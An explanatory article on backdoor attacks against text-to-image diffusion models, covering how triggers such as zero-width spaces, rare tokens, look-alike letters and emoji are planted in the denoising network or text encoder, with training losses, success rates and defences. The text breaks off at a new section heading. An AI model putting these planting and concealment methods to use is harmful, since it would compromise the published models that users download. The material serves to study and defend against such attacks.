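# Rare tokens, word combinations and emotion words as backdoor triggers in text-to-image models

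## How a text-to-image model reads a prompt, and what a backdoor changes

A text-to-image diffusion model generates an image from a written description called a prompt. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. Training one from scratch takes a huge number of captioned images and a lot of computing power, so many people download a model that someone else has published.

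A backdoor is a hidden change to a text-to-image model that alters its output only when a trigger is present. The trigger is a piece of text, or a property of the text, that the attacker picked in advance. The target is what the attacker wants the model to draw, such as a patch in a corner, an object, a style, an added element or a whole picture. Researchers have built triggers from invisible characters, made-up words, pairs of ordinary words, emotion words and described scenes. How each trigger works depends on how the model turns the characters of a prompt into an image.

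### From characters to a picture

These experiments usually use Stable Diffusion, an openly published family of models. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) list its three parts in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. The autoencoder translates between ordinary images and a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. The denoising network does the drawing on the latent.

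When the model receives the prompt "a photo of a beautiful cat", a tokenizer lower-cases the text and splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer and text encoder both come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, gives the vocabulary size as 49,152. Frequent strings have their own entries, and the tokenizer builds anything else from fragments, down to single letters if necessary. All six words in this prompt are common enough to get one token each. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) uses the nearly identical example "a photo of a dog" to show how each token becomes a numeric ID. With a marker added at the start and another at the end, the prompt becomes a list of eight numbers. The list no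 longer contains the spelling, and two strings that look the same on a screen can produce quite different lists.

The text encoder replaces each number by a vector, its embedding, and then adjusts every vector according to the tokens that precede it. It never looks ahead. So the vector for "cat" can carry some trace of "beautiful", while the vector for "beautiful" carries nothing of "cat", and only the end marker has the whole sentence behind it. CLIP itself uses the end marker's vector as its summary of a text. Stable Diffusion uses more: according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from the group that released the model, the whole sequence of vectors goes to the denoising network. A single odd token can therefore act through its own vector and through every vector after it. (The later SDXL model has two text encoders, which Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*,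 give as one reason for its greater size.)

Meanwhile the drawing starts from a latent full of random noise. The autoencoder shrinks each side of an image by a factor of eight, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a latent of 64 by 64, with four numbers at each point. At every step the denoising network estimates the noise in the latent and takes some of it away. Its training objective, in the notation of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, is to get that estimate right:

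$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise actually added, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $y$ the prompt, $\tau(y)$ its embeddings, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate. The text enters through cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V=W_V\,\tau(y)$$

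The three matrices $W$ are learned in training, $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's internal representation of the half-finished picture, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each point of the picture supplies a query, and each token supplies a key and a value. Where a query matches the key of "cat", the softmax gives that token a large share of the weight (the shares at each point add up to one), so the value of "cat" contributes heavily to the output at that point. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes these layers as working at resolutions of 64, 32, 16 and 8, so the prompt acts on both fine and coarse grids.

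One can plot the weights for a single word as a map over the picture. In *A-STAR* (2023), the map for "cat" falls on the spot where the cat appears. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows similar maps for each word in Google's Imagen model. Some backdoor detectors use these maps. After the last denoising step, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

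### Where a backdoor can sit

An attacker can interfere at almost any stage of this process. The smallest change is to add a new token to the vocabulary. Huang and colleagues associate the new token with a few pictures of the target and leave the denoising network and the autoencoder unchanged. If the prompt lacks that token, its embedding never enters the computation, so the model generates images as it did before.

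A tampered text encoder can pass misleading embeddings to an unmodified denoising network. Gu (2024), in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, cites such attacks alongside others on the tokenizer and the denoising network. Huang and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, argue that attacking the encoder gives limited control over the image because it barely affects the diffusion process.

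In the denoising network, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the natural place to look for a backdoor, because the text affects the picture only through those two projections. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made this observation in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* while working on personalization, which means teaching a model a new concept, such as somebody's own dog, from a few pictures. When they retrained the whole network on such pictures, the cross-attention layers changed far more than the rest, although they hold only 5% of the parameters. They found that changing only the key and value projections and adding one new token was enough to teach the concept. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor by editing the same two matrices.

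A backdoor could also fit in a small file. The method of Kumari and colleagues saves only 75 MB of changes, compared with 3 GB for a model personalized with DreamBooth, an older method. Users load small add-on files like these on top of a base model, so a defender who verifies only the base model has not verified everything the user is running.

Gu even calls personalization a form of backdoor, since it too trains the model to produce a specific output in response to a specific cue. That seems right as a description of the mechanism. Huang and colleagues create their attack by keeping the personalization procedure and swapping the pictures, so that the words "[V] dog" are paired with photographs of a backpack. The two cases differ in whether the person typing the prompt knows what the cue has been trained to produce.

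### The two conditions

Write $G$ for the original model, $G'$ for the tampered one, $T$ for the set of triggered prompts, $g$ for the target and $z$ for the initial noise. A backdoor has to satisfy

$$G'(y,z)\ \text{shows}\ g \quad \text{if } y\in T, \qquad\qquad G'(y,z)\approx G(y,z) \quad \text{if } y\notin T$$

Suppose the trigger is the phrase "beautiful cat" and the target is one specific dog. The backdoored model must then generate that dog for "a photo of a beautiful cat", but still generate the cat that the original model would have drawn for "a photo of a cat".

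An attacker who controls the training can write both conditions into one objective, with $d$ for some measure of difference and $\lambda$ for the weight on staying normal:

$$\min_{G'}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\in T}\big[d(G'(y),\,g)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\notin T}\big[d(G'(y),\,G(y))\big]$$

Chen and colleagues use a version of this that requires no images. Their attack term pulls the keys and values for a triggered prompt towards those that the original model computes for a description of the target. Their stay-normal term keeps the keys and values for fragments of the trigger unchanged. Because this second term doesn't cover unrelated prompts, they have to check afterwards that the model still behaves normally on them.

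The usual scenario is the one in which the attacker has this much control. Huang and colleagues assume someone who runs the whole training procedure, publishes the result on an open platform and knows nothing about what its users will type. Chen and colleagues assume much the same and add a further worry, that people reuse the generated images as training data elsewhere. The older scenario, which Gu takes from work on image classifiers, gives the attacker much less. There the attacker only slips poisoned examples into a dataset,

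$$D_{\text{modified}} = D_{\text{poisoned}} \cup D_{\text{benign}}$$

and somebody else does the training. The attacker keeps the poisoned share small to avoid notice, and the untouched examples do the job of the stay-normal term for free.

### Four things "rare" can mean

Papers in this field like to call a trigger rare, and they can mean quite different things by it.

If a string has no entry in the vocabulary, the tokenizer splits it into pieces that do. The standard example is the placeholder "[V]", which becomes "[", "V" and "]" unless somebody adds an entry for it. *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that Textual Inversion adds a token to the vocabulary and DreamBooth does not; these are the two best-known personalization methods. A string without its own entry can still carry meaning for the model through its pieces. *DreamBooth* (2022) warns against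 random strings such as "xxy5syt00" because the tokenizer may cut them into single letters, and the model has strong associations with those letters.

A token may instead have an entry in the vocabulary but rarely occur in the training captions. *DreamBooth* recommends such tokens because the model has little to unlearn, whereas it would first have to detach a word like "special" from its old meaning. The early public implementation used "sks". Kumari and colleagues similarly initialize their new token with the embedding of a rare one.

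How often a backdoor goes off by accident depends on how rare its trigger is in users' prompts, which can differ from how rare it is in captions. A shop's product code, for example, could appear in thousands of scraped captions and never in a prompt. Gu comes closest to this sense of rarity, remarking that attackers often choose rare tokens to be inconspicuous and that common words used as triggers can spoil ordinary pictures. But Gu gives no count of what people type, and frequency in captions is a doubtful substitute.

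Finally, a trigger can be an unusual combination of common words. Chen and colleagues use a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. Each element is familiar, but few prompts contain them all. Huang and colleagues use "beautiful car", which is a weaker example because the pair itself is common. Sooner or later a user will ask for a beautiful car without knowing that the phrase is a trigger.

### What the measures measure

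The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts whose image shows the target. The rate excludes clean prompts, so a model that drew the target for every prompt, triggered or clean, would still score 100%.

The false trigger rate measures part of this. It is the share of prompts that set off the backdoor with only a piece of the trigger, or something like it. When Chen and colleagues switched off their stay-normal term on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the false trigger rate was 77.78%. With the term on, at the weight they chose, it fell to 3.04%. The attack success rate was 100% in both cases, so it could not distinguish the two models.

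For clean prompts, researchers mostly use two other metrics. The CLIP score relies on how CLIP was trained. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains that training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between the embeddings of an image and its own caption, and lowered it for mismatched pairs. Researchers can therefore embed a prompt and the resulting picture and measure their similarity, or compare two pictures in the same way. In *DreamBooth*, pictures of personalized objects scored about 0.31 against their prompts, and even real photographs of the same object scored only 0.885 against each other. Small gaps matter. Stable Diffusion with DreamBooth scored 0.305 for agreement with the prompt and Textual Inversion scored 0.255, and people comparing the two preferred DreamBooth for prompt agreement by 81% to 12%. The image-to-image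 score does not reliably separate different objects that fit the same description, such as two yellow clocks, which is a problem when the target is one specific object.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network turns every image into a vector, and one summarizes each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its vectors:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

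A lower FID is better. The two sets compared are normally generated pictures and real photographs. Using 5,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, Chen and colleagues measured an FID of 24.49 for an untouched model and 48.70 for one with a backdoor triggered by sentence structure. The CLIP score on clean prompts, multiplied by 100, fell from 26.44 to 15.85. They attribute the damage to the attack's changes to the text encoder. That can't fully explain it, because Rickrolling, another encoder attack in the same comparison, left the model practically undamaged, with an FID of 24.81 and a CLIP score of 26.92.

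The second condition is that the backdoored model draws the picture the original model would have drawn, but neither number measures this directly. FID measures how closely the pictures as a group resemble photographs, and the CLIP score measures how well each one fits its prompt. Chen and colleagues also report LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. They are evidently comparing each model's pictures with the untouched model's, since the untouched model scores exactly zero. The VillanDiffusion attack has an FID of 24.48 and a clean CLIP score of 26.45, both within 0.01 of the untouched model's scores. Its LPIPS is 0.67, the highest in the comparison, so the pictures it draws on clean prompts are noticeably different from the original model's.

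## Invisible characters and made-up words that change a patch, an object, a style or the whole picture

A zero-width space (U+200B in Unicode) is invisible on screen, so someone who copies a prompt containing one sees nothing unusual, but the tokenizer receives an extra character and produces a different list of numbers. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) used this character as the trigger for their BadT2I attack because they wanted one that people would overlook and that would barely change the prompt's meaning.

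People rarely type a zero-width space by accident, so someone has to put it in the prompt. An attacker might do so, as in Zhai and colleagues' example, to get pornographic pictures past a filter with a harmless-looking prompt. A stranger might also include one unknowingly by copying a prompt from a web page.

BadT2I changes the denoising network and leaves the text encoder and the autoencoder alone. The paper argues that an earlier attack, which altered the text encoder and used look-alike letters as triggers, had only limited control over the picture. BadT2I puts its trigger at the front of the prompt, where it can affect the vector of every word that follows.

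### Three targets and their losses

Zhai and colleagues tested three trigger effects on Stable Diffusion 1.4: putting a small fixed picture in the upper left corner, turning one object into another, and imposing a style. Here $y$ is an ordinary prompt, $y^{+}$ is the same prompt with the trigger in front, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise estimate of a frozen copy of the original network. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings.

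For the patch, the attacker pastes it onto ordinary training pictures and adds the trigger to their captions. With $z^{p}_t$ for the noisy latent of a patched picture, the loss is

$$L_{\text{patch}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^{p}_t, t, \tau(y^{+})) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

This is the standard training objective applied to altered pictures. The stay-normal term ties the network to the original's estimates whenever the trigger is absent:

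$$L_{\text{normal}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) - \hat\epsilon(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Training then minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, $\lambda L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{normal}}$, and the other two attacks use the same sum with a different $L_{\text{attack}}$.

Turning dogs into cats is harder, because ordinary datasets don't contain the same scene once with a dog and once with a cat. Zhai and colleagues get around this by starting from captioned pictures of cats and rewriting only the captions. The network in training receives a noisy picture of a cat together with the trigger and a caption about a dog. The frozen copy receives the same noisy picture with the true caption. The loss pulls the first estimate towards the second:

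$$L_{\text{object}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{cat}}_t, t, \tau(y^{+}_{\text{cat}\to\text{dog}})) - \hat\epsilon(z^{\text{cat}}_t, t, \tau(y_{\text{cat}})) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here the stay-normal term uses pictures of dogs with their own captions, so that "dog" keeps its usual meaning when the trigger is missing.

The style attack needs no special pictures at all. The frozen copy reads the prompt with a phrase such as "black and white photo" added, and the network in training reads the prompt with the trigger instead:

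$$L_{\text{style}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y^{+})) - \hat\epsilon(z_t, t, \tau(y_{\text{style}})) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

After training, the invisible character works as an abbreviation for a phrase that the original model could already draw.

### Success rates and clean pictures

To measure success, Zhai and colleagues trained a separate image classifier for each kind of target and counted the triggered pictures in which the classifier found the target. They computed FID for clean prompts on 10,000 MS-COCO captions.

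| Target | Attack success rate (%) | FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | – | 12.97 |
| Patch: landscape | 97.8 | 13.00 |
| Patch: line-drawn face | 88.5 | 13.30 |
| Patch: letter M | 98.8 | 13.44 |
| Dog to cat | 65.8 | 12.75 |
| Motorbike to bicycle | 73.0 | 12.95 |
| Black and white photo | 75.7 | 13.16 |
| Watercolor painting | 60.1 | 13.25 |
| Oil painting | 64.9 | 13.16 |

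The patches succeed far more often than the objects and styles. Classifier error can't explain most of that gap, at least for styles. The style classifier was over 95% accurate at telling styled from unstyled pictures generated by the untouched model, so it should have recognized most of the watercolors if the backdoored model had produced them. The object classifier is a little less trustworthy because it was trained on real photographs, where it reached "over 90%" accuracy, but was then used on generated pictures.

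The model also learned the patch in a quarter of the training that the other two attacks needed. Zhai and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learn pixel information faster than meaning. They may be right, but a patch is also simpler to learn because it is identical in every picture, whereas the cat has to fit whatever scene the prompt describes.

None of the backdoors changed FID much. The largest increase was 0.47, far less than the doubling that Chen and colleagues measured for a backdoor triggered by sentence structure. The two object backdoors had slightly lower FIDs than the untouched model, but the differences of 0.02 and 0.22 are too small to draw conclusions from.

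### What the trigger attends to

Zhai and colleagues put the trigger in front of the prompt "A dog runs across the field" and plotted the trigger's cross-attention weights over the image. In the model trained to add a patch, the weights were concentrated on the patch. In the model trained to turn dogs into cats, they were concentrated on the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears. In the model trained to make images black and white, they were spread over the whole image. All three maps are consistent with the idea that the trigger steers generation exactly where the target differs from the normal image.

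They leave out the possibility that some of the trigger's influence could reach the picture through the word "dog". The trigger comes first, so the encoder also mixes it into the vector for "dog". A map of the trigger's own weights wouldn't show this influence.

The dog-to-cat backdoor also worked on a word that was not used in its training. Given the trigger and "puppy", the model drew a kitten. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor operates on meaning rather than on specific words, but they show only an example picture and don't say how often it happens. Still, the result is what one would expect, because the attack leaves the text encoder unchanged. An encoder trained on captions should give "puppy" and "dog" similar vectors, so a denoising network that has learned to handle one will probably handle the other similarly. A defender who looks only for the exact words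 used in training would underestimate what such a backdoor can change.

### Rare and common triggers

Zhai and colleagues also tested visible triggers by putting three backdoors into a single model, each with its own rare token: "alz" for the landscape patch (98.1% success), "zshq" for dog-to-cat (61.8%) and "sks" for black and white (72.9%). Each rate was within four percentage points of what the zero-width space had achieved for the same target. FID rose to 13.49. Visible nonsense tokens and invisible ones seem to activate a backdoor about equally well, and the main advantage of an invisible one is that a person reading the prompt won't spot it.

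Common words were harder to use as triggers. Zhai and colleagues used "I love diffusion", which the tokenizer splits into four familiar tokens, to trigger the landscape patch. At first the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of these words, so a user who wrote "I love" in an ordinary prompt might set off the backdoor.

They fixed this by changing the prompts in the stay-normal term so that some contained fragments of the phrase and others contained the whole phrase somewhere other than the beginning. In their sample pictures, the patch then appeared only when the prompt began with the complete phrase.

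The stay-normal term of Chen and colleagues had the opposite gap, since it left out unrelated prompts. A backdoor triggered by common words evidently needs to protect both unrelated prompts and fragments of the trigger. A zero-width space is a single character, so it has no fragments to protect.

This comparison of common and rare triggers is weaker than it looks. Zhai and colleagues show sample pictures for the common phrase but report neither a success rate nor a false trigger rate. They also call the first, leaky version "vanilla", which elsewhere in their paper means training with no stay-normal term at all. If it means that here too, the repaired version differs in two ways, and one can't tell how much the added fragments contributed. (Researchers testing detectors later trained a BadT2I model with another everyday sentence, "I like this photo.", as the trigger. That sentence isn't in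 the original paper.)

### Removing the trigger or the backdoor

Zhai and colleagues tested ONION, a defence from work on text classifiers, which uses a language model to find and delete words that don't belong in the prompt. Against the landscape patch, a mild setting lowered the attack's success rate from 97.8% to 82.2%, and the strictest lowered it to 17.8%. But ONION also deleted words the user had intended, and at the strictest setting FID on clean prompts worsened from 13.00 to 18.86.

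They conclude that ONION can't stop the attack without ruining the model. They didn't test a much simpler remedy for this particular trigger. English prompts don't need zero-width spaces, so a service could delete them from every prompt before tokenizing it. This wouldn't stop visible triggers such as "sks" or "I love diffusion".

Zhai and colleagues found that further training on ordinary captioned pictures did not remove the backdoor from the patch model. When they put the trigger at the front of some of those captions and left the pictures normal, the patch quickly disappeared. Putting the trigger at random positions weakened the backdoor only gradually. To remove the backdoor quickly this way, a user would need to know both the trigger and where it belongs in the prompt.

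### Replacing the whole picture

*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) has a cruder goal, which is to make the model draw one fixed picture whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the prompt asks for. It too leaves the text encoder unchanged and uses a small add-on file to alter only the denoising side.

Their loss is simpler than those of BadT2I. With $y^{*}$ for a caption that has the trigger at its end, $z^{g}_t$ for the noisy latent of the target picture $g$, and $\eta_c$ and $\eta_p$ for two weights,

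$$L = \eta_c\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y)) \rVert^2 + \eta_p\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z^{g}_t,t,\tau(y^{*})) \rVert^2$$

Both halves are the ordinary training objective. The first pairs each caption with its own picture, and the second adds the trigger to the same captions and pairs them with $g$.

No part of this sum refers to the original model. The clean half trains the network to fit a new collection of captioned pictures, while BadT2I's stay-normal term trains it to match the original model. This probably explains why Chen and colleagues found VillanDiffusion's pictures for clean prompts so different from the original model's.

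Chou and colleagues tried ten triggers, including the made-up string "mignneko", the rare token "sks", ordinary words and strings of emoji. They trained on two datasets, one of cartoon creatures (only 833 images) and one of celebrity faces, and used two target pictures, a cat and one labelled "hacker". They counted a generated picture as a hit when the mean squared error between it and the target fell below a threshold. For seven of the triggers, the table gives the percentage of hits for triggered prompts, with the percentage for clean prompts in brackets.

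| Trigger | Creatures, cat picture | Creatures, hacker picture | Faces, cat picture | Faces, hacker picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mignneko" | 99.6 (13.3) | 100 (15.7) | 99.8 (7.0) | 100 (1.0) |
| "sks" | 28.1 (16.5) | 88.8 (75.5) | 99.5 (5.5) | 100 (0.5) |
| "fedora" | 96.0 (13.7) | 100 (11.6) | 99.8 (7.4) | 100 (0.7) |
| "latte coffee" | 99.2 (11.2) | 100 (4.4) | 63.5 (4.1) | 100 (1.8) |
| "spying" | 65.1 (28.1) | 100 (17.7) | 99.9 (7.5) | 99.6 (0.8) |
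| "cat" | 70.3 (13.3) | 90.4 (64.7) | 52.7 (4.8) | 100 (0.9) |
| "anonymous" | 22.9 (17.7) | 88.4 (77.9) | 4.1 (6.0) | 80.9 (2.0) |

The bracketed numbers matter as much as the others. On the creatures with the hacker picture as the target, "sks" scores 88.8%, but the model also drew something close to the target for 75.5% of clean prompts. Its FID on clean prompts was 169.82, against 70.35 for "mignneko" with the same target. The smaller bracketed values are harder to interpret, because some of those clean pictures may show the target and others may only happen to be close to it pixel by pixel.

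On the faces, clean quality held up. For these seven triggers FID stayed between 16.9 and 20.9, lower than the 24.52 of the clean model. ("Kitty", which later tests of detectors use as a VillanDiffusion trigger, is not among the ten that Chou and colleagues report.)

### Does a meaningless trigger leave the target free?

Attacks like these suggest but don't prove that a trigger without meaning can take on any target, because the model has no prior meaning to overcome. *DreamBooth* recommends rare tokens for personalization for the same reason. If this were true of backdoors, "sks" should always work better than everyday words, and a word whose meaning clashes with the target should work worst.

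The VillanDiffusion results don't fit that pattern. On the creatures, "sks" failed with both pictures, while "latte coffee", which has a clear meaning, worked with both. With the cat picture on the faces, the reverse happened. The most telling trigger is "cat", which on the faces produced the hacker picture every time but the cat picture only about half the time. If the word's old meaning had caused those failures, by making the model draw some other cat that the pixel threshold would reject, it should have interfered with the hacker picture even more.

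"mignneko" isn't a clean example of a meaningless string either, because the tokenizer splits it into several pieces and its last four letters spell the Japanese word for "cat". The trigger worked equally well for both pictures.

Chou and colleagues offer a different explanation based on caption similarity, the cosine similarity between a caption's embeddings with and without the trigger. If the trigger hardly changes the embedding, the denoising network receives nearly the same input either way and can't learn to respond differently, because the encoder is frozen. It then tends to draw the target for both triggered and clean prompts. The results for "sks" and "anonymous" on the creatures with the hacker picture match this pattern. If this explanation is right, meaningless triggers could even work less well, since a token that adds nothing to a sentence may also barely change its embedding.

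Caption similarity can't fully explain the results either. Chou and colleagues say that "anonymous" performs well on the face dataset, where it has low caption similarity. It reaches 80.9% when the target is the hacker picture, but only 4.1% when the target is the cat picture, which is below the rate for clean prompts. The trigger and the dataset are the same in both cases, so the similarity presumably is too. Something about the target also matters, but their experiments don't isolate it.

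BadT2I's results suggest the same thing. The zero-width space has almost no meaning, yet its success rate ranges from 60.1% for watercolor to 98.8% for the letter M. The most likely reason is that a meaningless trigger leaves the meaning of the other words intact. To replace a dog, for example, the backdoor has to override the word "dog" while still following the rest of the prompt. A patch leaves most of the requested image unchanged and a fixed picture ignores the prompt entirely, so either may be easier to learn than a partial override. The two papers measure success differently, so a comparison between them is only weak evidence.

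A meaningless trigger such as "mignneko" benefits the attacker because ordinary users are less likely to activate the backdoor by accident than with a common phrase such as "I love". Both meaningless triggers and real words such as "fedora" can be used for many different targets.

### Mismatched and matched captions

Zhai and colleagues put "data poisoning" in their title, but their attacker controls the training. Someone who can only slip examples into a dataset can't add a stay-normal term or use a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. They also tested this weaker attack for the patch, mixing poisoned pictures into the training data without the stay-normal term. At every setting they tried, the full method gave a lower (better) FID on clean prompts and a patch closer to the intended one. Clean examples evidently preserve the model's normal behavior less well than a direct comparison with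 the original model does.

People who read the data may also spot the poisoning. Pairing a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog, or the same picture with a hundred different captions, creates mismatches that a person would notice. A filter that drops pairs with low CLIP scores might also remove them. Researchers call this a dirty-label attack. The patch is a milder case, because the rest of the picture still fits its caption.

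*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, describes what it claims is the first clean-label attack on these models, meaning that every poisoned picture matches its caption. The attacker adds nearly invisible noise to the picture and rewrites the caption with synonyms and a different sentence structure, which together become the trigger. Presumably the noise gives the network something besides the visible scene to associate with the rewritten caption. The paper reports that the attack has a high success rate, reduces quality on clean prompts only slightly, and evades mainstream defences, including commercial content filters.

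If those results hold up, checking that captions match their pictures won't be enough to show that a dataset is safe. Deleting odd characters or unknown words from prompts won't help either, because these triggers contain none.

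## Look-alike letters in the text encoder

The Latin o, the Cyrillic o and the Greek omicron look the same on most screens, but each has its own Unicode number, so a tokenizer treats them as different characters. Such letters are called homoglyphs. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, used them to trigger backdoors in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The title refers to the internet prank of disguising a link to a Rick Astley music video, and one of the backdoors' targets is a picture of him dancing.

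This attack changes only the text encoder, which BadT2I leaves unchanged. The attacker needs a copy of the public encoder and a collection of English captions, but no pictures and no knowledge of the rest of the victim's model. They then publish the tampered encoder under a name that is easy to mistake for the original's. Someone still has to put the look-alike letter into a prompt. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a malicious tool, presented as a way to improve prompts, could swap in the character.

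### A teacher and a student

The attacker starts with two copies of the clean encoder. One, the teacher, stays frozen. Training changes only the other, the student, which becomes the tampered encoder. Write $\tau$ for the teacher, $\tau'$ for the student, $y^{+}$ for a caption with the trigger in it, $y_g$ for a text describing the target, and $w$ for an ordinary caption. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{backdoor}} = \mathbb{E}\big[d(\tau(y_g),\,\tau'(y^{+}))\big], \qquad L_{\text{normal}} = \mathbb{E}\big[d(\tau(w),\,\tau'(w))\big]$$

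and training minimizes $L_{\text{normal}} + \beta L_{\text{backdoor}}$, where $\beta$ is a weight. For $d$ they use the negative cosine similarity. The backdoor loss makes the student give a triggered caption the embedding that the teacher gives the target text. The other loss is the stay-normal term.

Neither loss includes an image. If training succeeds, the denoising network receives almost the same numbers for a triggered prompt as it would for an explicit request for the target, so it draws the target. The attacker can therefore choose anything the clean model can draw from a description. Struppek and colleagues point out that the backdoor fails if the model can't draw the target. An exact patch in an exact corner would also be hard to specify in words. These limits may be part of what Zhai and colleagues meant when they said that encoder attacks have limited control over the picture.

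### A hidden prompt or an added attribute

To plant a hidden prompt, the attacker replaces every Latin o in a caption such as "A boat on a lake" with a Cyrillic one. The attacker gives the altered caption to the student and "A photo of Rick Astley dancing" to the teacher. The teacher gets that same text for every triggered caption, so the student learns to ignore the rest of the caption.

To plant an attribute, the attacker replaces one letter in one word, and the teacher receives the caption with the attribute in place of that word. If the trigger is in "on" and the target is a black-and-white photo, the teacher would receive "A boat black and white photo a lake". This caption still includes the boat and the lake, so the picture should still show them. The word that holds the trigger is lost, so Struppek and colleagues add a spare keyword to the prompt and put the trigger there when they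 want to change only the style.

When the trigger is a single look-alike letter, the image sometimes keeps traces of the user's request even though the hidden prompt should have replaced it, and removing them takes several such letters. This happens especially when the trigger is in an added keyword. A likely reason is that the encoder computes each word's vector only from that word and the ones before it, so a trigger in the last word can't change the vectors for earlier words such as "boat" and "lake".

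Attributes have a different weakness. They sometimes fail on subjects with a very distinctive appearance, such as celebrities.

### Success and clean quality

Struppek and colleagues didn't think an attack success rate described this kind of attack well, so they mainly measured similarities. In the table, "similarity to target" compares the embedding of a triggered prompt with that of the target text, and "clean similarity" compares the original and tampered encoders' embeddings of ordinary captions. ImageNet accuracy is how often CLIP, using the tampered text encoder, picks the right label for a photograph. The last column is the CLIP score between the pictures and the target text, multiplied by 100. Every row except the first averages five encoders, each with a different hidden prompt.

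| Encoder | Similarity to target | Clean similarity | FID | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Picture vs target text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.82 | 30.31 |
| Cyrillic o | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.24 | 30.79 |
| Greek o | 0.90 | 0.98 | 17.61 | 69.07 | 30.93 |
| Korean look-alike | 0.90 | 0.98 | 17.60 | 69.05 | 30.93 |
| Armenian look-alike | 0.90 | 0.98 | 17.52 | 69.00 | 30.89 |
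| Cyrillic o, no stay-normal loss | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.21 | 29.06 |

The untouched encoder's score in the last column is for prompts that ask for the targets openly. The triggered pictures fit the target text just as well. They score slightly higher, but the untouched encoder's figure covers 35 target texts and the others cover five. The choice of letter made practically no difference. Without the stay-normal loss (bottom row), the encoder becomes useless for ordinary prompts.

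*BackdoorDM* (2025), a later, independent benchmark of attacks on diffusion models, measured success rates by having GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The hidden prompt succeeded 96.8% of the time and a black-and-white attribute 96.3%. The benchmark also measured how much of the unrelated content in the prompt survived, which was 5.5% for the hidden prompt and 65.9% for the attribute. The low figure for the hidden prompt is expected, since that attack is meant to discard the user's request. The attribute attack is meant to keep the rest of the picture, but it kept less than BadT2I, which preserved 90.7% with the same target. Part of the gap probably comes from the attack's design, which loses the word containing the trigger.

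### Which characters, and how many at once

Struppek and colleagues list 17 possible replacements for the letter o. Ten are Latin letters with accents or other marks that a careful reader can see. *BlackMirror* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, tests the attack with "phôto", where the circumflex is visible, but treats the change as invisible.

Some of these characters are also ordinary letters in other languages. A French speaker might type ô, and a Russian prompt is full of Cyrillic o's. Struppek and colleagues trained and tested on English captions, so their results don't measure how often such users would trigger the backdoor by accident. The risk is small for English prompts, much as it is for a zero-width space.

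Emoji also work as triggers. One encoder had five hidden target prompts, and a different emoji at the end of the user's prompt triggered each one, though the evidence consists of sample pictures. Emoji are visible, but people are used to seeing them and may not be suspicious. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) similarly favors look-alike letters and common words over rare words such as "cf", which people and defences easily notice.

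Struppek and colleagues planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, each triggered by a different character. As the number of hidden prompts grew, triggered embeddings moved further from their targets and ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, but FID improved and sample pictures still showed the right targets with all 32 in place. Adding more attribute backdoors hardly changed these measures. This difference seems reasonable, since a hidden prompt has to map every possible caption to a single point, while an attribute leaves most of the caption's meaning unchanged.

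A service could scan prompts for non-Latin characters, although that would be awkward for people who don't write in English. Struppek and colleagues also expect the scan to miss emoji and acronyms used as triggers.

### Models with several text encoders

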